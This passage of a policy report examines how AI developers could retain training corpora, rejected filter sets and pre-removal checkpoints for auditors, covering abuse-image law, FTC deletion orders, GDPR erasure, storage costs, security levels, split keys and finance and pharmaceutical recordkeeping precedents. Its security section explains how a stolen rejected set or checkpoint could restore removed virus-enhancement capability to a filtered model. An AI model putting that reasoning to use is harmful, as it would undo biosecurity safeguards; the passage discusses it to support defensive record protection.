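Developers have the least freedom with child sexual abuse images. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess them, with no exemption for AI developers or their auditors. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The rule is this strict because every copy is a further violation of the child in it, and an archive of such images could leak.

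The word "knowingly" gives developers an incentive not to check their image data, since a developer that runs a good filter soon knows what the data contains and one that never checks may not. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, online service providers do not have to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it. A company that runs a public chatbot is probably such a provider, but a laboratory that only collects data and trains models may not be.

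Once it reports, the provider must also preserve what it reported for one year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in 2024. It must store the material securely and limit which employees can see it. It may keep the material longer to help reduce the online sexual exploitation of children, and a provider could perhaps argue that improving a filter serves that purpose. The duty is meant to help the police, so it covers only what the provider reported, and it gives outside auditors no right to see the material.

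A developer therefore cannot keep everything such a filter rejects, as it could with virology papers. It can keep the filter version, the logs and the numbers of its reports to NCMEC. A verifier can then check the final corpus against the fingerprints of known abuse images that child protection organisations compile. Many of these fingerprints are perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, still match after an image is resized or slightly altered.

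In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method to confirm over 1,000 abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. LAION, which published the list, withdrew it and in 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links. Thiel could do this without an archive of the images because the list was still available. But fingerprints only find images that somebody has already catalogued. To measure how many new abuse images a filter would miss, a verifier would have to work with an organisation that is legally allowed to hold test images.

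### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has repeatedly made companies delete models along with the data behind them. It first did so in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected data from Facebook users. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with millions of users' faces. The FTC imposed similar terms in 2022 on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 it did the same with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

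The argument for these orders is that a company that only pays a fine keeps the product, so it may still be better off for having broken the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

Deletion also destroys evidence about the model. After Everalbum complied, nobody could test how much its users' photos had improved the software or whether the software worked worse for some groups of people. The loss could be greater with a language model, because these orders typically cover anything developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. An order about one dataset could therefore require the company to delete the released model and every checkpoint saved after training on that dataset began. If the company had used unlearning to remove weapons biology from the same model, the evidence of whether this worked would be lost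 too. Under the EDPB's opinion, EU privacy regulators can similarly order the erasure of unlawfully used data, or of the whole dataset or the model if that is proportionate.

An agency could avoid most of this loss by having experts test the model before it is deleted, or by placing a sealed copy with a court. FTC orders commonly let a company keep material that another law or court order requires it to keep. A statute requiring companies to retain checkpoints could therefore override the deletion requirement in such an order, though the company would still have to stop using the model.

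### An erasure request for an archived document

Suppose a nurse in Lyon posted her name and home address in a forum thread, and a developer copied the post into a training corpus of a billion documents. The developer released a model in 2027 and voluntarily keeps the corpus until 2037 so that auditors can check its biology filter. In 2030 the nurse demands that the developer erase her data.

The developer normally has one month to respond. It first has to find the post in the raw corpus, the final corpus and the backups, which is easy if she supplies the web address. It could argue that it still needs the corpus for audits, but if she objects, it must show compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. It almost certainly can't, because a random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 0.0003% chance of including her post, and the post has nothing to do with viruses, so the developer should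 delete it.

One deletion does not harm the audit, but 10,000 might, because a verifier in 2035 could not tell whether the missing documents were personal posts or papers on enhancing viruses. A dishonest developer could also use false erasure requests to remove embarrassing documents. To be safe, the verifier would have to count every missing document as possibly hazardous, and 10,000 is a large number next to the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter. The developer could reduce this problem by having an outside custodian classify each document before deletion and record only its category, such as "forum post, no biology".

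If the developer made a hash commitment, it can keep the post's hash so that the rest of the corpus stays verifiable. But without a secret salt, that hash may be personal data, since it could confirm that the nurse's post was in the corpus. If the developer used a salt, it can delete the salt along with the post, and the remaining hash will reveal practically nothing about her. But the hash can then no longer be used to prove that the missing document was a forum post.

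An auditor also cannot repeat the training from hashes. OPEN-1B, for example, had 80,957 training steps and a checkpoint every 100. If the developer of a run like this erased 1,000 documents, each used in a different, random step, the auditor could not repeat those steps or any later ones before the next checkpoint. On average, the auditor would be unable to repeat about 43% of the run. The developer could prevent this by repeating each affected step before the deletion and saving the resulting weights.

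Sealed storage, such as an encrypted archive that opens only with keys from both the developer and an auditor, makes theft and misuse much less likely and strengthens the developer's case for keeping the corpus as a whole. But it does not satisfy the nurse's request, because storing personal data counts as processing under the GDPR. Encryption does help with backups that nobody can edit. If each document has its own key, the developer can destroy the key to the nurse's post and leave the other documents readable.

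Restricted processing, under Article 18 of the GDPR, means that a company stores data but does almost nothing else with it. A company cannot choose restriction instead of erasure, even for an audit archive, because it is mainly the person's right. The nurse could ask for it, for example, if she wanted the post kept as evidence for a lawsuit. It can also apply briefly while the developer considers her objection. During a restriction, an auditor could examine the post only with her consent or for a few other reasons, such as a legal claim or an important public interest.

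The nurse may also ask about the model. If it can reproduce her address, the developer might use unlearning to remove the address from the released version. The earlier checkpoint would still contain it, and a verifier would need that checkpoint to confirm that the unlearning had worked. The developer could test both versions, have an outsider witness the results, and then delete the old checkpoint. That would protect the nurse, but nobody could later compare the two versions with a better test. If the old checkpoint is also the only record of the model before the developer removed its virology knowledge, deleting it would destroy that evidence too.

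## What does keeping the records cost in storage and security?

Ten years of storage for every record a verifier might want costs roughly 0.1% of the price of training a large language model. Security is the harder problem, because the rejected data and the checkpoints saved before a removal contain what the developer wanted to keep away from other people.

### The storage bill

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. At about 4 bytes per token, the final corpus takes up 60 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). This is a cautious estimate, since Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public corpus with the same number of tokens, takes up 44 terabytes. A raw corpus can be many times larger. DCLM-Pool, a public collection of web text, has 240 trillion tokens, which would take up about 960 terabytes at the same rate.

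The size of a checkpoint depends on whether it includes the optimizer state. The weights alone take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. To resume training exactly, the developer also needs a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages for it, which add 12 bytes per parameter, as Han, Jiang and colleagues explain in *TierCheck* (2026). A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs 0.8 terabytes for the weights alone and 5.6 terabytes for the full state. *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly reports that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model.

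AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, charges about $1 per terabyte per month for its cheapest archive storage, according to its *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. The table uses that price for 120 months, assuming that the filter removed 8.42% of documents, the same share as the word list that O'Brien and colleagues used.

| Record | Size | One copy for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw corpus, 240 trillion tokens | 960 TB | $115,200 |
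| Final corpus, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | $7,200 |
| Rejected set | about 5.5 TB | about $660 |
| 100 checkpoints with optimizer state | 560 TB | $67,200 |
| Pre-removal checkpoint, weights only | 0.8 TB | $96 |
| Total | about 1,586 TB | about $190,000 |

Training a model of this size costs far more than storing its records. In 2025 Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of $170 million for Meta's flagship 405-billion-parameter model. The whole archive would add about 0.11% to that, and the hundred checkpoints alone about 0.04%. Shavit warned that each stored checkpoint may take terabytes, and thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

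The percentage should fall as models grow. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs about a hundred times the computation but only ten times the storage, if the number of checkpoints stays the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

Developers already save many more checkpoints than this to protect against crashes. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training that had 466 interruptions, or one about every three hours. A developer that saved the full state every hour for 54 days and kept everything would have about 7,300 terabytes, which would cost $870,000 to store for ten years. Keeping one checkpoint in thirteen would leave the hundred checkpoints in the table.

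Compression could reduce the cost further. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks the weights in a checkpoint 16-fold and the optimizer state by half, which would cut the hundred checkpoints to about 245 terabytes and save $38,000. But the method stores some numbers less precisely, so an auditor who needs an exact match, as in ReplayAudit, might not get one, and the saving is too small to justify that risk.

It is also cheaper to keep a rejected set than to rebuild it. Hugging Face needed 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to run one quality classifier over FineWeb. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip. At that price, running the classifier once would cost $9,000 to $18,000, compared with $660 to store its output for a decade.

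Experiments would add proportionally less to storage than they do to computing, because many of them use small models. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If a retention duty also covered experiments, keeping ten full checkpoints from each of a thousand experiments with one-billion-parameter models would take 140 terabytes and cost $16,800 over ten years.

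### What the monthly price leaves out

Blocks and Files reports that AWS charges $0.02 per gigabyte to retrieve archived files, or $0.0025 for a bulk request, which can take up to 48 hours. Retrieving the entire archive in the table in bulk would cost about $4,000. AWS's *Amazon S3* explains that AWS then bills for the temporary copy at its ordinary storage rate, in addition to the archived one. For 1,586 terabytes, this could reach $36,000 a month. A verifier would rarely need everything. The final corpus and two sets of weights would cost about $150 to retrieve and $1,400 a month to keep available.

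The number of files also affects the cost. AWS adds 40 kilobytes of index data to each archived file and charges part of it at the ordinary storage rate. If a developer stored a billion documents as separate files, the index data would cost about $26,000 over ten years, more than three times the cost of storing the 60 terabytes of text. Packing the documents into large bundles avoids this, but the developer then has to rewrite a whole bundle to erase one person's post.

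A second copy doubles the storage bill to about $380,000. AWS already spreads each file across separate sites, so a second copy with the same company adds little protection against disk failure. A copy with a different company or an outside custodian is more useful, because a single employee or a cancelled account could not then destroy both copies.

Developers that use their own disks face steeper price rises. *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a 30-terabyte hard drive rose from $495 to $1,216 in a year, according to an index from a storage vendor, and that two of the main manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports increases of up to 40% on one supplier's disk-based systems. The archive in the table would fill 53 such 30-terabyte drives, which now cost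 about $64,000 before servers, electricity and replacements. AWS's archive price is the same as at its launch in 2019, but it could change before 2036. Even at three times the price, one copy would cost about a third of one percent of the training run.

Original web pages take much more space than the text extracted from them. Hugging Face built FineWeb from 96 crawls by the nonprofit Common Crawl, each typically containing about 220 to 440 terabytes of content. Storing all 96 uncompressed for ten years would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. Since Common Crawl publishes its crawls, a developer could instead keep a list of the pages it used and their hashes, but a verifier would then depend on Common Crawl's copy.

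Storage becomes a burden with video. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes, so 10 million hours would fill 22,500 terabytes and cost $2.7 million to store for ten years. Denain and Wu's median estimate for training Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. If such a model had used 10 million hours of video, storing one copy of the data would add 15% to the median training cost. A developer could keep only the compressed version used in training. At 1 megabit per second, storage would cost $540,000, but a verifier could no longer run the original filter on the original files.

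Using the files can cost more than storing them. To test the pre-removal checkpoint, a verifier has to load 0.8 terabytes of weights into the memory of at least ten H100 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip machines. A week of testing would cost about $4,000 to $8,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. Repeating one of the hundred stretches of training would cost about 1% as much as the original run, or $1.7 million, which is nine times the ten-year bill for the archive.

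Old software is easy to store but can be hard to run. Copies of the training code and every program it depends on might take up tens of gigabytes, which costs pennies a month to store. Testing an old checkpoint does not require the original type of chip, because small rounding differences hardly affect test scores. Repeating the training exactly does require it, and Shavit expected that maintaining a compatible cluster might be quite difficult. A sensible precaution is to restore one checkpoint whenever the developer changes its hardware and run a short test with known answers.

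Staff are probably the largest cost. Somebody has to check hashes, renew contracts, handle erasure requests and keep track of what the files are. If this took a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $400,000 a year with overheads, it would come to $1 million over ten years. Large developers can easily afford that too.

### What a thief would gain

Even if everything in a rejected set was already on the web, the filter has separated it from most other text. Someone trying to enhance a virus would otherwise have to find the relevant papers among hundreds of millions of documents. Filters also remove harmless text, but a thief who had the classifier's scores too could start with the highest-scoring documents. The set may also include text from licensed journals or private sources that is hard to get elsewhere.

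The greater danger is that someone could steal the rejected set and use it to undo the filter. If the developer released the filtered model with open weights, the thief could train it further on exactly the documents it lacked. This took very little compute in the protein study. O'Brien and colleagues' language models needed much more training, but they too would eventually learn the removed material.

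A thief who stole a checkpoint saved before the developer removed an ability would get a model with that ability without training anything. If the developer added refusal training and other safeguards later, the stolen model would lack them. The theft would be irreversible because, as Shavit notes, people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

The better the unlearning worked, the more danger the old checkpoint adds, especially when the cleaned model has open weights. If unlearning mostly suppressed the knowledge, as in many of the models that Song and colleagues examined, an attacker could recover much of the ability from the released weights, so keeping the old checkpoint adds little risk. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the old checkpoint may be the only copy of the model that still has it.

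The security risk of keeping these records declines with age. By 2036, a checkpoint from 2027 will probably be weaker than models that anyone can download, so few thieves would want it. The risk from documents in a rejected set declines more slowly, because a working method for enhancing a virus still works ten years later.

### Security levels

The usual measure of how well model weights are protected is a five-level scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop professionals who try many targets and take whatever is easy. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

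In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its most capable model at the time, which aimed to stop well-resourced criminals but did not promise to stop the most capable states. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The duty to protect weights ends once anyone can download a more capable model. The Code also allows deletion, which is the cheapest way to comply for a company that has finished with a pre-removal checkpoint.

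These standards are mainly about weights, and some of their defences would not protect a rejected set. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying 0.8 terabytes takes more than a week, which gives security staff time to notice. The text of the 24,453 papers behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter would be only a gigabyte or two, which a thief could copy at the same speed in about twenty minutes or carry out on a memory stick.

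### Offline storage, split keys and smaller records

Offline storage protects well against remote attackers, but not against a dishonest employee with a key to the vault. The developer writes the files to tapes or disks, disconnects them and locks them in the vault. Tests then take place on an isolated group of computers, like the one Shavit proposed for checking transcripts. For a verifier, the main drawback is the added time. A cloud archive is not offline, even if retrieval takes 12 to 48 hours, because anyone with the right credentials can order the files. The delay does give the owner a chance to see the request in the logs and cancel the credentials.

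Splitting the encryption key prevents that employee, or anyone else, from opening the files alone. The developer encrypts the archive with one key and divides the key among several holders. A standard method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random line that starts at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It keeps one point on the line, (1, 10), and gives (2, 13) to a regulator and (3, 16) to a notary. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line can run through it from any starting number. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

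The spare share keeps the archive readable if one holder loses theirs. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share within ten years, an archive that needs both of two shares has almost a 10% chance of becoming unreadable. If any two of three shares are enough, the chance is about 0.7%. Split keys do not stop a developer from deleting the encrypted files, so the regulator or notary should also hold a copy of the files. Nor do split keys protect the files while they are decrypted for a test.

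Keeping only the scores and hashes of rejected documents removes most of the danger of storing them, but also most of their value. A verifier could still count the removed documents and confirm that a document supplied later was among them, but could not read them to judge whether the filter was right. The developer could add each document's title or web address so that the verifier could fetch it again. This works fairly well for journal articles and badly for web pages, which change or disappear. A thief could also use a list of the highest-scoring papers to find dangerous material, so the list needs protection.

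A random sample is a better compromise. O'Brien and colleagues' word list would have removed about 34 million of the 410 million documents in the main phase. The developer could publish a hash commitment for all the removed documents, have an outsider choose 1,000 of them at random, and then delete the rest. That is enough to estimate the share of correct removals to within about three percentage points. But a verifier could no longer train a small model with the removed documents put back in.

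None of these reductions works for the pre-removal checkpoint, and rebuilding it from the data would mean paying for much of the training again. Since the checkpoint takes up only 0.8 terabytes without optimizer state, it seems best to store it in a vault on an encrypted drive with a split key. This would probably stop criminals, but no developer can be sure of stopping a determined government.

### Who finds the burden heavy

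Company size alone is a poor guide to how much of a burden the archive would be. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are small next to OpenAI, but Denain and Wu report that in about a year MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million. The $190,000 archive is about 0.1% of either figure. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the average training cost of notable models from 2022 to 2025 at $18 million, and the archive would add only about 1% to that.

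Academic groups have small models, so their archives are small too. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Storing all its checkpoints with optimizer state would take about 18 terabytes and cost roughly $2,200 over ten years. Maintaining an archive that long is difficult because research grants often end after three years and the students who understand the files graduate. A private copy of a raw corpus the size of DCLM-Pool would also be disproportionately expensive, at about a quarter of the $476,000 computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' project.

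Open-model projects avoid much of the storage problem by publishing their records. Hugging Face released checkpoints for every 1,000 steps of its test models, along with the corpus and the educational-quality classifier. But a project cannot safely publish a rejected set full of papers on enhancing viruses, and volunteers rarely have a vault or security staff. Security has a large fixed cost, so it is most burdensome for the groups with the least to store. For a similar reason, Shavit wanted to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research from monitoring. But an exemption based on size alone would miss small projects with very dangerous rejected sets.

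## What do recordkeeping rules in finance show?

Financial regulators often require firms to keep original records, whereas AI laws mostly require descriptions. US brokers must keep a record of every trade and business message, and investment advisers must keep the evidence behind the returns they advertise. These duties are easiest to apply when a record is small and everyone agrees on what it includes. Regulators had much more trouble with trading software, because firms regard it as a trade secret, and with text messages, because nobody had clearly defined which ones firms had to keep.

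### Brokers' books

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 17a-4 in 1948. It covers broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. An examiner who suspects that a broker cheated a customer two years ago has to reconstruct who bought what, when and at what price, and a dishonest broker would gladly throw away the ledger. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the rule's current text in the federal government's online code, sets a period for each kind of record. These are some of them:

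| Record | Minimum period |
| --- | --- |
| Daily record of purchases and sales | 6 years |
| Business messages sent and received | 3 years |
| Compliance manuals, including every revision | Until 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Documents describing certain risk controls | Until 3 years after the firm stops using the controls |
| Reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months, unless the firm can produce them again on request |
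| Articles of incorporation | Life of the firm |

A broker that uses the same manual from 2020 to 2030 has to keep it until 2033, because the three-year retention period starts when use ends. The same starting point would suit filters, because developers reuse them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the period started when engineers built a filter, it could end while newer models still depended on that filter.

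The rule on unusual-activity reports gives brokers a choice similar to the one between keeping a rejected set and keeping the means to rebuild it. A broker may discard a report if it can run the same check again on the old data. If its software has changed, it can use the new software but must explain each change that affected the report. If it can no longer reproduce the report, it must hand over the parameters it used. Parameters alone would not be enough for a biology filter, since a threshold of 0.5 means little without the classifier that produced the scores.

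For many years, brokers that kept records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) reports the SEC's observation that many brokers' working systems, by contrast, were constantly updated. Since the 2022 amendments, a broker can instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, along with the information needed to re-create the original. It must also have a backup or some equivalent protection.

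WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) explains that the audit trail has to cover the daily record of trades but not each update to that record during the day. A rule for AI could similarly cover the checkpoint at the end of each training phase and leave out the hourly ones that developers save in case of a crash.

Neither storage method would work unchanged for a corpus that contains personal data. WORM storage would prevent a developer from erasing one person's forum post. An audit trail would let the developer remove the post from the working copy but require keeping the means to restore it, which defeats the purpose of erasure.

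The custody rules are easier to apply to AI records. A firm that stops being a broker must still keep its records for the rest of the required period. If a cloud company stores them, it must promise in writing to let the SEC examine them. One version of this promise also gives access to a trustee winding up a failed broker. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have no equivalent, so a bankrupt developer's archive could be lost when the developer stops paying for storage.

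### The records behind an advertised return

Suppose an investment adviser advertises that its clients earned 12% a year from 2010 to 2020. A reader cannot tell whether the adviser left out accounts that lost money. Under paragraph (a)(16) of Rule 204-2, in the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, advertising that figure obliges the adviser to keep all the accounts, working papers and other documents needed to support or demonstrate the calculation.

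The adviser must keep these records for five years from the end of the financial year in which it last published the figure. If it last used the 12% figure in March 2026 and its financial year ends in December, it must keep them until the end of 2031. By then the statements from January 2010 will be almost 22 years old. An adviser that wants to discard old records sooner has to stop advertising the result sooner.

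Until 2016 the duty applied only when the adviser sent the figure to ten or more people. Shartsis Friese (2016) told clients that it now covers written communications to any person, including one-on-one messages. For accounts that the adviser manages, complete account statements and the calculation worksheets satisfy paragraph (a)(16) of the rule. A separate paragraph requires the adviser to keep the written messages it sends and receives about the accounts' performance.

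The same principle could apply to a developer's published claim that it filtered its training data, but such a claim is harder to check. An examiner with the statements and worksheets can redo the arithmetic and should get 12%, but two experts with the same corpus and filter could still disagree about whether a paper on viral genetics was dangerous.

### Changes to trading software

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and orders sent to that server activated a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. Investigators of such an accident need to know which version was running on each machine, who installed it and whether anyone checked the work.

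In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has since January 2018 required investment firms that trade by algorithm to keep records of material changes to their trading software. For each change, a firm must be able to determine who made it and when, who approved it, and what it was. Firms that trade at high frequency must also keep time-sequenced records of their orders. With both sets of records, an investigator can match a burst of strange orders at 10:02 with a change that went live at 10:00.

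A developer could log its filter versions in the same way. Suppose the log records that an engineer lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 on 3 March and that the head of safety approved it. Anyone with the classifier could reverse that change and measure its effect. But if the entry is "retrained the classifier on 2,000 new examples", nobody can recover the old version from it, because retraining may have altered millions of weights. The EU's list does not include a copy of the earlier software.

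The list also omits the reason for a change, which is often the first thing people forget. The names would still help a verifier, who could ask the engineer and the approver if they can be found. The verifier would also need a link between the log and the filtering run, like the times on the orders. Without it, the developer could show that version 3 existed in March but not that it processed the whole corpus.

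Logs can also be wrong. Nobody at Knight noticed that the eighth server lacked the new code, so a log entry written that day could easily have recorded the installation as complete. Somebody had to look at the server itself to find the mistake.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried to go further in November 2015, when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Firms that traded automatically on US futures exchanges would have had to keep a repository of all the source code (the instructions that programmers write) they used in live trading, with an audit trail of who made each material change, when, and why. Of all the rules discussed here, this is the closest to a duty to keep filter versions, because an investigator could have run the old code as well as read about it.

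The proposal treated the repository like any other business record. The firm would have kept it for five years, open to inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly, arguing that their code was their most valuable secret and that a competitor who obtained it could copy their strategies or trade against them. They also argued that a subpoena gives due process, because a firm can refuse to comply and make the agency persuade a judge. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, became the proposal's best-known critic.

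Critics doubted that the government could keep the code safe, and they had good reason. In 2015 another federal agency, the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people.

The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, answered that the agency did not plan to collect code routinely but needed to know that the code would exist after a market disruption. Futures firms already had to open their other records to inspectors, and a trading strategy that a firm keeps secret can also be illegal. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require its staff to get a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners for each request. Giancarlo dissented because a vote would still let the agency approve its own demand. He became acting chairman two months later, and the CFTC never adopted the rule. It formally withdrew the proposal in June 2020.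 The general principles that replaced it that December cover how exchanges should prevent disruptions from electronic trading and do not require a code repository.

Most of the anger was about access to the code, but the retention duty was in the same proposal and failed with it. A rule requiring firms to keep five years of code on their own servers and hand it over only after a court order would have met the due process objection and most of the secrecy objection. AI developers would probably raise the same objections to open inspection of their filters and checkpoints, and more forcefully for a pre-removal checkpoint, because a leak could harm people other than the developer.

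Even a duty only to retain source code would have been a problem for the many trading firms that used software from outside vendors. They had never had its source code, so they could not have put it in a repository. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model has the same problem with the original training data. The duty would have to fall on the company that made the artefact, or require that company to keep it for its customers.

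### The $2.3 billion in penalties for missing messages

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep all communications relating to their "business as such". By about 2020, many employees were discussing business on WhatsApp and in personal text messages, which their firms did not record. The SEC penalised 16 firms a total of $1.1 billion in 2022 and another 26 firms $393 million in August 2024, according to Finance Magnates. It brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onward, with penalties totalling $2.3 billion, or about $24 million each on average, according to an SEC release in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

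The firms had archives, but their employees were using other channels. The cost of storage does not explain the missing messages. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that the average broker-dealer spends about $5,000 a year storing all the records Rule 17a-4 covers and 254 hours of staff time a year preserving them. Storage for all 3,298 firms comes to about $16.5 million a year, so the penalties would have paid for 139 years of it.

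The industry complained mainly that the SEC punished firms for missing records without showing that anyone had been harmed. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, calls the violations technical in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* and criticises the SEC for giving firms too little credit for trying to comply. ICI, the fund industry's association, describes the penalties against asset managers as "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

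Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during most of these cases, called recordkeeping "vital to maintain market integrity", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC modernizes recordkeeping rules*. The SEC also argued in 2022 that the firms' failures had probably kept relevant messages from its investigators, which is a good reply to the complaint about harm. If a regulator could penalise a firm only after proving harm, the firm that lost its most incriminating messages would be the hardest to punish. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a developer that had deleted a filter.

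The industry has a stronger case on vagueness. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it. A message reading "call me about the Acme deal" clearly counts, but "running late for the client lunch" may not. An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. The FRONTIER Act would, because it doesn't define "materials supporting the report".

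The SEC has since reversed course. *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* (Nicholson) reports that the agency announced its last cases of this kind in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers. In the April 2026 release, under new chairman Paul Atkins, the SEC wrote that the 95 actions had "identified no direct investor harm" and reflected what it now considers a misreading of the law.

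Total SEC penalties have fallen. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC obtained $343 million in total civil penalties in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That is less than the $393 million from the single round of messaging cases in August 2024. The SEC now concentrates on fraud and harm to investors, but still brings some cases over compliance rules, including the duty to supply accurate trading data on request.

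The SEC also plans to loosen the rules. Its 2026 agenda lists changes to the recordkeeping rules for brokers and advisers, both labeled "deregulatory", according to Sidley. SIFMA (2025) wants a single three-year retention period for communications, instead of three years for brokers and five for advisers. It also wants to end the requirement for written promises from cloud companies, some of which refuse to give them. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had scheduled two proposals for October, but neither appears to have come out by early December.

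The SEC went from imposing over a billion dollars in penalties in one round to bringing no new cases, while the wording of the duty to keep messages stayed the same. A ten-year duty on AI developers would run through at least two US presidential elections, so a developer might reasonably guess that some future regulator would not enforce it. Unlike a fine, a copy of the files held by an outside custodian would still protect the evidence if the regulator stopped enforcing the duty.

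### Trades and training data

A trade record contains the security, price, quantity, time, account and a few other details, perhaps 500 bytes in total. A broker that handles a million trades a day would produce about 0.75 terabytes of these records in six years. The final corpus in the storage example, which is for only one model, takes up 60 terabytes, 80 times as much. Cost is still not the main obstacle, because storing the entire example archive costs about $19,000 a year, less than four times what the SEC estimates an average broker spends on storage.

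A bigger difference is that AI training records are harder to search and read than trade records. An examiner can ask for every purchase of one company's shares on 3 March and get a complete answer in seconds, because all trade records have the same fields. A training corpus has no field that marks a document as useful for enhancing a virus, so the examiner has to rely on classifiers and expert readers. Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to be able to supply electronic records in human-readable form. A checkpoint has no such form, so a developer would also have to preserve the software that runs the model.

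Brokers also need most of these records to settle trades, bill customers and answer complaints, so the rule mainly stops them from discarding the records too early. A developer has similar reasons to keep a final corpus it may reuse, but much less reason to keep data it rejected.

Finally, outsiders can check a broker's records against other people's. The other party to a trade, the exchange, the clearing house and often the customer have their own records of it, so if a broker changes a price in its books, the other copies will not match. A developer's records have far fewer independent copies. A cloud company's bills could confirm roughly how much computation a training run used, and a publisher could confirm which journals it licensed to the developer, but usually no one outside the developer has a copy of the filter or the rejected set.

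## What do recordkeeping rules in pharmaceuticals show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the laboratory that tests a generic drug to keep some of the tablets, which preserves evidence that the manufacturer does not control. The FDA introduced this rule after manufacturers cheated by sending laboratories another company's product instead of their own.

### The generic-drug scandal

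Before selling a generic drug, a company usually has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name original, meaning that the body absorbs both in the same way. To test this, a laboratory gives both products to volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood.

SmithKline's blood pressure drug Dyazide was difficult to copy. Bolar Pharmaceutical emptied Dyazide capsules into its own capsule shells and sent those for testing, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014). The laboratory was therefore comparing Dyazide with itself, so the results were bound to match. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* recounts that a second firm, Vitarine, admitted a similar substitution. Even if the laboratories had kept complete and honest records, those records would have described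 tests of the wrong drug.

In 1982 PharmaKinetics, the laboratory that tested Bolar's products, wrote to Bolar questioning whether one product was what Bolar said it was. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked legitimate, testing went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. The agency found the letter only when it later investigated the industry.

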